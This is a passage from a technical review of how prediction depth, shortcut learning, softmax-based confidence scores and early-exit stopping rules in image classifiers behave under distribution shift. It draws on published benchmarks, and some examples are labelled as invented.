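| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.74% | 99.50% |
| Patched KMNIST (1.1) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.97% | 68.78% |

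Blanking the cue beside the clothing reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing when the cue was an easy MNIST image, but made almost no difference when it was a harder CIFAR-10 image. Ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem, because the network that failed scored slightly higher than the robust one while the cue was present.

The last row is less clear-cut because accuracy without the cue had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across the runs. Murali and colleagues explain that the two features differ in mean depth by only 1.1, so networks with different random seeds came to rely on different features. Mean depth seems to predict which feature a network will use only when the gap between the features is fairly large.

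MNIST appears in the table both as a cue and as the intended feature, with a mean depth of 2.2 in both roles. After the shift, the network was 99.50 per cent accurate when MNIST was the intended feature beside CIFAR-10, but only about as accurate as chance when MNIST was the cue beside Fashion MNIST. A feature's depth therefore cannot show whether the network should be using it, because that depends on which correlation survives the shift, and the network's activations contain no information about that.

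The experiment does not show how depth behaves on the shifted images. The table gives depths for each dataset on its own, and Murali and colleagues did not report depths for the stacked images, with or without the cue.

### White patches, chest drains and backgrounds

In another experiment, Murali and colleagues added a white patch to the images in all ten classes of KMNIST, at a different position for each class. A VGG16 trained on the patched images had a mean prediction depth of 1.06 on them, compared with 5.25 for a VGG16 trained and measured on the original images. When tested on the original images, the network trained with patches was right about 8 per cent of the time, slightly below the 10 per cent expected from guessing, while the other network was right about 98 per cent of the time.

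The average depth of 1.06 was measured on patched images and the 8 per cent accuracy on unpatched ones, so these figures don't show whether the first network's predictions resolved early or late once the patches were gone. The experiment does show that a suspiciously low average depth before the shift preceded a near-total failure after it.

Chest X-rays can contain a cue that nobody planted. Doctors treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a drain, which is visible in later X-rays. Murali and colleagues trained a DenseNet121, a convolutional network with 121 layers, to detect pneumothorax in a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.74 for those without, with the same healthy patients in both comparisons. The network therefore did worse on untreated patients, who have the most to gain from a diagnosis.

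The mean prediction depth was 53.43 in a dataset where every patient with pneumothorax had a drain, and 75.33 in one where none did. Murali and colleagues do not state whether a single trained network produced both averages. If it did, the result partly supports treating late predictions as less reliable, because predictions for the patients without drains were both later and worse. The drain should mislead a network mainly when a patient has a drain but no pneumothorax, and Murali and colleagues report no separate result for such patients.

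Their experiment on NICO++, a collection of photographs sorted by background, comes closer to that situation. In 90 per cent of the training images, cows stood on grass or birds were on water, and the test images reversed the pairing. A ResNet18 reached 97.2 per cent accuracy in training but 59.9 per cent on the reversed test. When trained on a balanced set, where both animals were equally common on both backgrounds, it reached 80.2 per cent on the same test. The background correlation therefore lowered test accuracy by about 20 points, and the remaining errors had other causes.

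The depth histogram for the biased training set peaked at layer 1, and balancing the data shifted the distribution towards later layers. These depths also come from training images. Murali and colleagues do not report accuracy by depth on the reversed test images, which would show directly whether the early-resolved predictions were the wrong ones.

### Why an easy cue wins

To explain why a network tends to rely on the cue, Murali and colleagues use the idea of usable information, which is the information about the label that a specified family of models can extract from the input. Mutual information, by contrast, measures how much the input reveals about the label given unlimited computing power. Encrypting every photograph with a reversible code would leave the mutual information unchanged but make the task almost impossible for a network.

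For a single example, one compares a model g′ that sees the input x with a model g that sees an empty input:

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y).

PVI stands for pointwise usable information, and each term uses the probability that the model gives to the true label y. With two equally common classes, g gives y a probability of 0.5 because it does not receive the input. If g′ gives y a probability of 0.99, the input has provided 0.99 bits. At 0.6 it has provided 0.26 bits. At 0.1 the value is −2.3 bits, because the input led the model to give the wrong class a probability of 0.9.

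A white patch in a fixed place gives a convolutional network nearly all the information it needs to predict the label. In the KMNIST experiment, the remaining uncertainty about the label was 0.0024 with the patch and 0.0585 without it. For the X-rays, it was 0.1171 with drains and 0.2321 without them. Training rewards a network for reducing this uncertainty, so it favors use of the cue.

Murali and colleagues also prove a proposition linking prediction depth to usable information. Suppose most images in a dataset with the cue resolve by layer L, and most images in a dataset without it resolve after a later layer K. Under further assumptions about how quickly information can grow from layer to layer, the dataset with the cue has more usable information. The two bounds in their proof give this result only if the distance from L to K is at least the number of layers after K, so a slightly lower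 average depth is not enough to show that a dataset has more usable information.

Usable information depends on the data used to measure it. If the backgrounds later switch classes, the prediction that gained 0.99 bits in training may lose several bits, even though the network and its early layers are unchanged. Low prediction depth means that the network extracted its answer easily, and a correlation that no longer holds can still be very easy to extract.

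### How far shortcuts belong to early layers

Later work suggests that not every shortcut resolves in the first few layers, which makes it harder for a developer to know where to look. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained networks on clean data and on data with an added shortcut, such as a digit matching the class in the corner of each CIFAR-10 photograph. They also trained hybrids in which some blocks of layers learned from clean data and others from the altered data. They then compared error rates on clean test images, where the shortcut no longer predicted the label, to estimate how much each block contributed to the increase in error.

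No single block accounted for all of the damage. Early layers contributed mainly by encoding the shortcut, and late layers mainly by losing the features that would have worked on clean data. An early mistake might therefore persist to the output because the late layers have little left with which to correct it. This is an inference, since Tsoy and Konstantinov measured error rates, not prediction depths. How the damage was distributed also varied widely across datasets and network designs, so a universal threshold for a "suspiciously early" prediction is unlikely.

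How early a shortcut affects a network's predictions also depends on its type. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) fitted linear probes to trained medical classifiers and measured the probes' confidence as the distance of their outputs from 0.5. Shortcuts spread across the whole image raised confidence in the earliest layers, while localised shortcuts raised it only in later layers. A chest drain is a localised cue, and the NIH histogram of Murali and colleagues peaked at layer 40 as well as layer 4.

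A late resolution therefore does not rule out a shortcut. *SpurAudio* (2026) tests sound classifiers that learn each class from a few recordings. It compares their accuracy when background sounds keep their usual association with the classes and when they don't. With five recordings per class, the gap in a ResNet12 was already 5 to 8 per cent after the first block of layers and grew to about 10 per cent at the final one, so the late layers relied on background sounds even more than the early layers did.

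### A missing cue and a misleading cue

The correlation between a cue and a class can break because the cue disappears or because it appears with another class. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports an experiment that covers both cases, using a classifier trained on dogs, ships and cars from CIFAR-10, with a coloured square in the corner of some of the dog pictures. As the share of marked dogs in training rose, accuracy fell on dogs without the square and on ships with it. The experiment did not measure prediction depth, but the definition of that measure suggests what might happen in each case.

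For a dog without the square, the early layers lack the feature that usually settles the answer. The nearest training images may be a mixture of classes, and the predicted class may change from layer to layer until later layers detect the ears and legs. Prediction depth then rises, which could serve as a warning. But depth may stay low if the absence of a cue also predicts a class. Few healthy patients have chest drains, for example, so the prediction for a sick patient without one may resolve to "healthy" in the early layers.

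If a ship image contains the square, its early activations may lie close to those of the marked dogs and be read as "dog". If the later layers never change that reading, the network outputs "dog" with a low prediction depth. The sequence of readings would not distinguish this mistake from a correct answer about a marked dog, so a user who trusted early resolution would accept it.

An example with invented numbers shows how far this could reverse the relation between depth and accuracy. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 photographs of cows and birds. It relies on the background for 450 of its 500 early-resolved predictions, 120 of its 300 middle ones and 20 of its 200 late ones. It bases the rest on the animal, and these are right 90 per cent of the time at early and middle depths and 80 per cent at late depths. Suppose also that swapping the backgrounds changes neither the depths nor which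 feature the network uses.

| Predictions | Number | Background always fits the label | Background fits half the time | Background never fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 500 | 99% | 54% | 9% |
| Middle | 300 | 94% | 74% | 54% |
| Late | 200 | 82% | 77% | 72% |
| All | 1,000 | 94.1% | 64.6% | 35.1% |

The early-resolved predictions go from the most accurate to the least accurate. They are the least accurate group even in the middle case, where the background merely stops being informative. Using late resolution to detect errors gives an AUROC of 0.79 before the shift and 0.19 after a complete reversal, which is worse than chance. If a user kept only the early half of the predictions, the error rate would rise from 1 per cent to 91 per cent.

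This result depends heavily on the assumption that depths stay constant. With a cow on water, the early layers may indicate "bird" and the late layers "cow". The reversal is stronger if the network settles late on "cow", which is correct, and weaker if it settles late on "bird", which is wrong. The example is also harsher than the one comparable measurement, in which the biased network of Murali and colleagues still got 59.9 per cent right on reversed photographs.

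### What a histogram can establish

A defender of early resolution can accept all of these experiments and reply that they address a different question. Murali and colleagues compare the depth histogram of a whole dataset with how hard the task ought to be. Pneumothorax is difficult even for radiologists, so a large peak in the first layers is suspicious. They then use Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence an output, to see what those layers respond to. They do not score the reliability of any single prediction or claim that a prediction is doubtful because it resolved early.

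An early peak can also occur without a shortcut. Fashion MNIST is an easy task, and Baldock and colleagues found that most of its images resolved at the input, before the network had computed anything. A rule that rejected every early prediction would discard many correct answers there. A developer could instead check the histogram for shortcuts first, then use depth to rank predictions.

The check can be run early in training. Murali and colleagues saw the suspicious peak within two passes through the training data, while the usual plots of accuracy and AUC did not show it. But interpreting the peak requires knowing how hard the task should be for a network, which may differ from how hard it is for people. The check also works best when the cue affects many images. If only one photograph in a hundred has a misleading background, the histogram will barely change, although the predictions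 for those photographs may all fail after a shift.

The method can also work with measures of difficulty other than prediction depth. Murali and colleagues repeated the KMNIST experiment using the average entropy of the outputs from an ensemble of linear models. It was 0.107 with the patches and 1.04 without them, so this simpler measure also exposed the shortcut. On the X-rays, an ensemble of small convolutional networks revealed some simple artefacts but missed the chest drains, apparently because the networks lacked capacity. When Murali and colleagues trained the same kind of small network to recognise drains directly, it reached an AUC of only 0.58. An ensemble of larger networks might have found the drains, but they did not train one because of the computation required.

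## The case that final-layer confidence is enough

A third view is that the network's final outputs already rank its predictions well by reliability, so it hardly matters whether early resolution points to an easy image or to a shortcut. To find likely errors after a shift, a user would then need only a score such as the largest softmax probability, which takes almost no compute. The benchmarks that support this view compare many confidence scores, often on shifted images, but none of them tests prediction depth. The claim that depth adds little is therefore an inference from their results, partly supported by the finding that depth correlates with the output margin on unshifted images.

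### The scores and their cost

Four common scores use only the logits. They need no further training and only a little arithmetic after the network classifies an input. The table gives their formulas and their values for two invented sets of three logits.

| Score | Formula | Logits 4, 2, 0 | Logits 4, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | max p(c) | 0.867 | 0.787 |
| Entropy | −Σ p(c) log p(c) | 0.44 | 0.67 |
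| Output margin | largest logit − second largest | 2 | 2 |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(z_c) | −4.14 | −4.24 |

A prediction is more suspect if its MSP or margin is low, or if its entropy or energy is high. These scores can disagree. One prediction can look more reliable than another by MSP and entropy, equally reliable by margin, and slightly less reliable by energy. The margin depends only on the top two classes. Energy depends on the overall level of the logits, so adding 10 to each of them lowers the energy by 10 and leaves the other three scores unchanged. With only two classes, MSP equals 1/(1 + exp(−margin)), so MSP, margin and entropy always rank predictions in the same order.

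The Mahalanobis distance uses the activations h(x) of the layer just before the logits, so it is not strictly a final-layer score. It compares them with the average activations μ_c of each class in the training set:

d(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

S is a covariance matrix shared by all the classes. Its inverse gives less weight to deviations in directions where the activations normally vary a lot. The method needs one pass over the labelled training data to estimate the averages and S, and then computes the distance from each new input to every class. Like the probes behind prediction depth, it compares an input with the training data, but only in a single layer.

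A deep ensemble consists of M networks trained separately on the same data. It averages their probabilities, p̄(c) = (1/M) Σ p_m(c), and uses the MSP or entropy of the average as its confidence score. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives "dog" 0.9, the average is close to even, so the ensemble's confidence is much lower than either network's. Training, storage and computation all increase M-fold. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble by training only one network and running it repeatedly with some activations randomly switched off. Jaeger and colleagues used 50 such runs per input.

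Prediction depth, with its neighbour search at every layer, would have to improve on scores that are practically free.

### The 2019 study of calibration

In an influential early comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They tested the networks on images with 16 types of distortion at five strengths. As the distortions grew stronger, accuracy fell and calibration got worse, which seems at first to count against final-layer confidence.

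Poor calibration is usually corrected with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant chosen on held-out data. This worked well on unshifted and mildly shifted images, but calibration error rose considerably under stronger shifts. Under those shifts, ensembles of ten networks were better calibrated than the other methods, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help, so the ensembles' advantage probably did not come from their size alone.

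An ensemble may no longer be necessary. *Density-Softmax* (2023) reports better accuracy and calibration than deep ensembles on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, at nearly the speed of one ordinary network. Later benchmarks also measure error detection separately from calibration. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) found that temperature scaling greatly improved calibration on ordinary ImageNet images but ranked errors no better than an unmodified network. The 2019 results mostly concern calibration and provide much less evidence about ranking.

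### Ranking without calibration

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. A network classifies 1,000 images, each with a confidence of either 0.9 or 0.4, and is perfectly calibrated on unshifted images. Then a shift makes most of its correct predictions wrong.

| Images | Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 0.9 | 720 | 80 | 90% |
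| Unshifted | 0.4 | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| Shifted | 0.9 | 180 | 320 | 36% |
| Shifted | 0.4 | 20 | 480 | 4% |

Overall accuracy falls from 80 to 20 per cent, and the expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.45. The AUROC for error detection does not change, because 90 per cent of correct predictions and 40 per cent of wrong ones have high confidence before and after the shift. A random wrong prediction has lower confidence than a random correct one with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The two tie with probability 0.42, and ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75. The AUROC depends on how confidence is distributed among correct predictions and among wrong ones, but not on how many there are of each.

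After the shift, a user who keeps only the predictions with 0.9 confidence is right 36 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for one who keeps everything. But the error rate under the same rule has risen from 10 per cent to 64 per cent. Final-layer confidence can therefore be enough to decide which predictions a person should check first, even when it can't guarantee a maximum error rate.

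### Error detection on shifted images

Something close to this example happens on ImageNet-C. Mucsányi and colleagues used it to test how well 18 methods, all built on a ResNet-50, distinguished right from wrong predictions at each strength of corruption. Accuracy fell below 25 per cent at the strongest level, but the AUROC for error detection stayed almost constant across levels for every method except the Mahalanobis distance. The choice of method also made little difference on clean images, where most AUROCs were within 0.014 of an ordinary network's.

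These AUROCs come from corrupted images alone, so a score could not do well merely by separating corrupted images from clean ones. It could still benefit from the mix of corruptions, for example by giving low confidence to all the noisy images. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) tests this for MSP, entropy, margin and energy, again with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. On the raw scores, the better score in each pair never fell behind the other by 0.01 or more when the mix of corruptions changed. The test covers one network and 1,000 original images, so it offers only modest reassurance.

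FD-Shifts, the benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues, covers more kinds of shift, including corruptions, unseen sub-classes and new classes. Its data range from CIFAR photographs to wildlife camera images and tissue slides, and it uses both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method they took from the literature beats MSP across this range.

ConfidNet, which trains an extra component to estimate the probability of the true class, did slightly better than MSP with a convolutional network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Its area under the risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 1,000, was 88.8, against 93.0 for MSP (lower is better). But on shifted wildlife photographs, ConfidNet scored 144, about twice MSP's 69.5. This makes ConfidNet hard to recommend when the type of shift isn't known in advance.

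The Mahalanobis distance shows a similar pattern with the vision transformer. It did worse than MSP on corrupted CIFAR-10 images (16.0 against 9.77, where lower is better) and on unseen sub-classes of CIFAR-100 (158 against 70.0). It did better than MSP on some new classes, such as TinyImageNet pictures shown to a CIFAR-10 network (185 against 208).

The conclusion of Jaeger and colleagues about "plain softmax" covers two versions, one from a single run and one averaged over dropout runs, and neither was better in both of these tests. The averaged version did better with the convolutional network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images (81.4 against 93.0, where lower is better), but far worse with the vision transformer on shifted tissue slides (304 against 62.5).

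*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compares more competing methods on larger networks. It averages error-detection performance over 77 shifted versions of ImageNet. Of these, 75 are corruptions, one is a set of naturally occurring hard photographs, and one is a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The table gives average AUROCs for three of the paper's networks. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, and the other two are convolutional.

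| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Energy | 0.7739 | 0.7601 | 0.6746 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |
| Trust Score | 0.8262 | 0.8357 | 0.8073 |
| MSP plus a feature distance (CANARY) | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

On ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis distance did worse than guessing. Trust Score is the method in the table most similar to prediction depth, because it compares an input's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. It scored below MSP on all three networks, by at most about 0.03.

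Shin and Kim's own method, CANARY, removes the main directions of variation from the activations before the logits, then measures the distance between the remainder and training examples of the predicted class. Adding this distance to MSP raised the average AUROC by less than one percentage point on each of the three networks.

### From these results to prediction depth

Shin and Kim give a reason for the small gain. Training pushes the classes apart in the directions that determine the logits, so a distance that measures this separation mostly repeats information already in the softmax. On ordinary validation images, measuring the distance to examples of the predicted class instead of the whole training set raised the AUROC by 5.6 points when they used the distance alone. When they combined the distance with MSP, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points.

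The same may be true of prediction depth, which also reflects how well the network separates the classes. If the last layer preserves that separation, prediction depth adds little information beyond the MSP. I find this plausible, but the experiments measured distances only in the layer before the logits. Prediction depth also uses earlier layers, where two inputs can differ even if their final activations are the same.

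Adding a weaker score can also make error prediction worse. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) used logistic regression to predict a network's errors on CIFAR-10 from MSP, entropy and a feature distance. Adding the distance to MSP and entropy lowered the AUROC from 0.9235 to 0.8814. This may be because logistic regression fits probabilities and does not directly optimise the ranking. The experiment used one network and no shifted images, so it does not show whether the same would happen under shift.

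Rounding can make a new score look more useful than it is. Jaeger and colleagues found that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounded the MSP of a vision transformer to exactly 1 for 82 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, so those images could not be ranked against each other. With 64-bit arithmetic, the AUROC rose from 85.9 to 94.9 per cent. A depth score tested against the rounded MSP could seem to add information only because it breaks these ties.

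### New classes call for other scores

Scores based on the geometry of the activations are better at recognising unfamiliar classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 20 scores on networks trained on CIFAR and TinyImageNet. They sorted the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far groups by how much each differed from the training classes. They then looked for groups of leading scores with no statistically significant differences between them.

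Scores based on softmax probabilities detected errors best for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. For out-of-distribution detection with convolutional networks, energy and the largest logit worked best on datasets similar to the training data. Geometric scores, such as the distance to the boundary between classes, became more competitive as the datasets became less similar. With vision transformers, the best out-of-distribution scores mostly measured how badly a simplified model of the training activations reconstructs a new input.

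This study gives limited support to the third view because its error detection results come from unshifted test sets. Its shifted data contained only new classes, and on that data the scores had to separate unfamiliar images from images the network had classified correctly. The evidence that probabilities rank errors well after a shift therefore comes from FD-Shifts and the ImageNet studies.

The two tasks differ enough to change which method looks best. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), one vision transformer trained on ImageNet detected new classes with an average AUROC of 87.2 per cent using the Mahalanobis distance, 81.0 using MSP and 72.4 using energy. Even if a depth score recognised unfamiliar classes well, that would not refute the third view, which concerns errors among known classes.

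### Overconfidence and shifting thresholds

Confidence can stay high or even rise under distribution shift. Most of the methods that Ovadia and colleagues trained on handwritten digits gave high confidence to images from a different dataset, for which every answer had to be wrong. *Efficient Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration via Variance-Based Smoothing* (2025) reports that some networks were more confident under noise than on clean data. If confidence rises by the same amount for right and wrong predictions, their ranking by confidence stays the same, but an equal rise is not guaranteed.

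The choice of score also matters. In *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared average scores on ImageNet and several shifted versions of it. Under shift, entropy tended to rise and MSP to fall, as they should. But the variance of the softmax scores usually fell, which Kasa and colleagues interpret as a false sign of lower uncertainty.

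That finding is weaker evidence against final-layer confidence than it first appears. For one prediction over k classes, the variance of the probabilities is (1/k) Σ p(c)² − 1/k². It is largest when one class has all the probability and zero when every class has the same share. A fall in this variance therefore means that the probabilities have become more even, which agrees with the rise in entropy. The finding is a good reason not to treat high variance as a sign of doubt, but it does not show that MSP or entropy fails. The reported values are also averages over whole datasets, so they do not show how well any of the scores ranks individual errors.

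Another experiment by Kasa and colleagues shows a more practical weakness. They used conformal prediction to return a set of classes instead of one, with a threshold chosen on ordinary ImageNet images so that the set should contain the true class 90 per cent of the time. On drawings and other renditions, the sets contained the true class only 50 per cent of the time. They then enlarged the sets using the entropy of the model's predictions on the new, unlabelled images. This raised the figure to 72 per cent, but the average set grew from about 3 classes to 23. The final layer gave some information about the size of the shift, but not enough to restore the intended 90 per cent.

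The claim about ranking also has exceptions. When Mucsányi and colleagues repeated their experiment on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, error detection got worse as accuracy fell. They suggest that ImageNet's much more varied training images may explain the difference. Most published work on prediction depth uses CIFAR-10 and similar small images, so depth may add more to final-layer confidence there than on ImageNet. Shin and Kim's results fit this idea, since their feature distance helped most on networks whose MSP ranked errors poorly. For two versions of the same vision transformer, the gain was 0.42 points with the weaker MSP and 0.08 with the stronger one.

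Even on ImageNet, an AUROC of 0.85 means that about 15 per cent of the pairs of one wrong and one right prediction are in the wrong order, so a better score is possible in principle. Shin and Kim argue that MSP has a blind spot because it reduces all the activations to one number. In ViT-B/16, small changes to the activations along 767 of 768 independent directions can leave MSP almost unaffected. But this is true of any smooth score that returns a single number, and it does not show that those directions contain information about errors. Shin and Kim treat the blind spot as only a necessary condition for improvement.

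*Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) claims a much larger advantage for using the other layers. Its detector, which tracks how activations change from layer to layer, had an AUROC of 79.0 per cent, compared with 50 to 55 per cent for confidence scores. However, the detector's AUROC has a spread of ±25.3 points, and the confidence scores did far worse than they do in the ImageNet benchmarks.

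Both kinds of score may miss some errors. CANARY cannot detect a shifted input whose activations are typical of the wrong class, and MSP is likely to be high for such an input. The bird images that networks misclassified as aeroplanes seem to be errors of this kind, and those predictions also resolved early.

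## How early decisions fare on corrupted and out-of-domain images

The most direct evidence about early predictions on shifted images comes from early-exit networks, which return an intermediate prediction as soon as a stopping rule accepts it. Researchers have tested these rules on corrupted photographs, drawings and noisy images. A correct answer was often available at some layer, but the rules usually failed to select it. These failures are only indirect evidence about prediction depth, because exiting early is not the same as resolving early.

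### Exits and stopping rules

A multi-exit network has small classifiers, called exits, attached to some of its middle layers. Each exit predicts a class with a softmax, as the last layer does. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitraș (2019) built each exit from a pooling step, which shrinks the layer's activations, and a single layer of weights. They placed six exits at about 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 per cent of the network's total computation, so an image can receive seven predictions, including the last layer's.

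A developer can freeze a trained network and train only the exits, which leaves the final predictions unchanged. Training both together usually makes the exits more accurate, but it also changes the layers that feed them.

The simplest stopping rule is a confidence threshold, which ends the computation at the first exit whose largest softmax probability is above a set value. If no exit passes, Kaya and colleagues return the most confident of the seven predictions, which may come from a middle layer. A patience rule instead stops once a set number of exits in a row predict the same class, and uses the last layer if that never happens.

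Mehra, Seto and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions*, added a stopping rule based on nearest neighbours. At each exit, the rule finds the training images whose activations are closest to those of the new image (50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100). It counts how many of these neighbours the exit assigns to the same class as the new image, and stops if the share is high enough. This resembles the probes behind prediction depth, but those use the neighbours' true labels and never stop the computation.

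### Overthinking on ordinary images

Kaya and colleagues say that a network overthinks when it reaches a correct prediction before its last layer. The remaining computation is wasteful if the final prediction is still correct, and destructive if it is wrong.

The main example was a VGG16 trained on TinyImageNet, with exits added to the frozen network. The last layer was right on 59 per cent of the test images, but at least one of the seven predictions, including the last layer's, was right on 75 per cent. For 16 per cent of the images, therefore, an earlier exit was right and the last layer was wrong. On CIFAR-10, 95 per cent of images did not need the full network, and stopping at the first correct prediction would have cut the average computation by 73 per cent.

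The best confidence threshold recovered little of the lost accuracy, raising the frozen VGG16 from 58.6 to 60.4 per cent. The correct predictions that the network later abandoned had an average confidence of only about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions, so they were usually below the threshold and were not kept. A usable rule therefore fell far short of the ideal one even on uncorrupted images.

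In one experiment that did alter the test images, they used a CIFAR-10 network with a planted backdoor, which made it answer "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the corner. With the square present, the last layer was right on 12 per cent of images, but the fourth exit was right on 87 per cent. A confidence threshold of 0.8 raised the network's accuracy on these images to 84 per cent. The square took effect late in the network, whereas the white patches used by Murali and colleagues produced very low prediction depths. One possible reason is that the early exits never learned to connect the square with dogs.

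### The 2022 corruption tests

Mehra and colleagues trained VGG16 and ResNet56 networks with six exits on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained the exits together with the rest of each network, then tested the networks on the ordinary test images and the standard corrupted versions of both datasets.

They first measured an ideal rule that stops at the first correct exit. It needs the true label, so no one could use it in practice. The table compares the rule's accuracy for ResNet56 with that of a separately trained ordinary network, which has no exits. The last column gives the rule's computation as a share of the ordinary network's.

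| Test images | Ordinary network | First correct exit | Computation used |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.2% | 96.3% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 66.7% | 80.1% | 44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.9% | 83.6% | 45% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 42.2% | 60.3% | 62% |

On corrupted images, the ideal rule raised accuracy by 13 and 18 points with ResNet56, and by 10 and 15 points with VGG16. Mehra and colleagues report an average saving in computation of 40 per cent, although their detailed figures imply savings of 38 to 61 per cent on the corrupted sets. Part of the accuracy gain may come from the joint training rather than from stopping early, because the comparison network had no exits.

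The usable rules did much worse. Mehra and colleagues tested each of the three at five settings, from lenient to strict. On corrupted images, the rules were only about 1 point more accurate than the last layer. They still saved some computation, but matching the last layer's accuracy took more computation than on clean images. On average, the gap between the usable rules and the ideal one was about 5 points wider on corrupted images than on clean ones.

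### Stopping too soon and stopping too late

To explain the gap, Mehra and colleagues divided the mistakes of a stopping rule into two kinds. Let O be the set of images that at least one exit classifies correctly, counting the last layer as an exit. For an image x with true label y, let ℓ*(x) be the first correct exit, ℓ(x) the exit that the rule chooses, and ŷ(x) the class it returns there. Then

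underthinking = {x in O : ℓ(x) < ℓ*(x)},

overthinking = {x in O : ℓ(x) > ℓ*(x) and ŷ(x) ≠ y}.

The rule makes an underthinking error when it stops before the network predicts the right class, and an overthinking error when it passes a correct exit and stops at a wrong one. This definition of overthinking is broader than the destructive overthinking of Kaya and colleagues, which covers only mistakes at the last layer.

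The table gives invented predictions and confidences for two photographs, both of dogs.

| Exit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo A | cat 0.55 | cat 0.85 | cat 0.60 | dog 0.70 | dog 0.80 | dog 0.92 | dog 0.95 |
| Photo B | dog 0.45 | dog 0.60 | cat 0.65 | cat 0.82 | cat 0.88 | cat 0.92 | cat 0.94 |

With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the rule stops at exit 2 for photo A and returns "cat". This is underthinking, because the first correct exit is 4. For photo B, the rule stops at exit 4 and returns "cat". This is overthinking, because exit 1 was already correct.

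No threshold gets both photos right. Raising it to 0.9 corrects only photo A, and lowering it to 0.5 corrects only photo B. Patience has the same problem, since requiring two matching exits in a row works only for photo B and requiring four works only for photo A.

The accuracy gap between a usable rule and the ideal one equals the number of underthinking and overthinking errors divided by the number of test images. Every rule misclassifies the images outside O, so the gap comes only from images in O. The ideal rule classifies all of those correctly, and a usable rule gets one wrong only by stopping too soon or too late.

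Corruption increased both kinds of error for all three rules. Stricter settings used more computation and reduced underthinking but increased overthinking, so the gap stayed about the same. The photos above show how this can happen.

### Why the rules choose badly

Mehra and colleagues regard poor calibration as the main cause. They measured root-mean-square calibration error, the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and found that it was higher on corrupted images at every exit. If an early exit is overconfident, its confidence in a wrong class can pass the threshold, and the network then stops before a later exit that would have classified the image correctly.

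I doubt that poor calibration explains the whole gap. If corruption had only raised every confidence by a similar amount, higher thresholds would have closed the gap, but they did not. The exits must also have given some wrong answers more confidence than right ones, or changed right answers into wrong ones. Mehra and colleagues did find that later exits more often misclassified corrupted images that an earlier exit had classified correctly. They attribute this to poor calibration too, but changing the predicted class is a different fault from misstating its probability.

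Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, give a more general reason for doubt. Whether to continue past an exit depends on how well the later exits would do, which calibration doesn't measure. For example, an exit is perfectly calibrated if it has a confidence of 0.6 and is right on 60 per cent of such images. Continuing wastes computation if the later exits would also be right on 60 per cent of them, but stopping is a mistake if they would be right on 95 per cent. In one test on ordinary CIFAR-100 images, a deliberately overconfident network achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and computation than a calibrated one.

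The nearest-neighbour rule fails for a related reason. Mehra and colleagues reduced the activations of clean and noisy images at several exits of a ResNet56 to two dimensions and plotted them. The noisy images formed less distinct groups in the early layers, and many lay close to training images from a wrong class. When most of an image's neighbours belong to the same wrong class, their high agreement makes the rule stop with a wrong answer. Two-dimensional plots can distort distances, but the rule's underthinking also increased under corruption, as expected if this explanation is correct.

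AugMix is a common training method that blends randomly altered copies of each image and penalises the network when its predictions for the copies differ. Mehra and colleagues applied this penalty at every exit. Calibration improved, the exits' predictions changed less often, and both underthinking and overthinking fell. The gap between the usable rules and the ideal one narrowed but remained wider than on clean images.

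The other remedy changed batch normalization, which rescales the network's activations using averages from the training data. Mehra and colleagues recomputed these averages on the corrupted test images. Accuracy rose by about 10 points, but calibration improved only slightly. Overthinking hardly changed and underthinking rose a little, so better features alone did not improve decisions about when to stop.

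### Seven chances to be right

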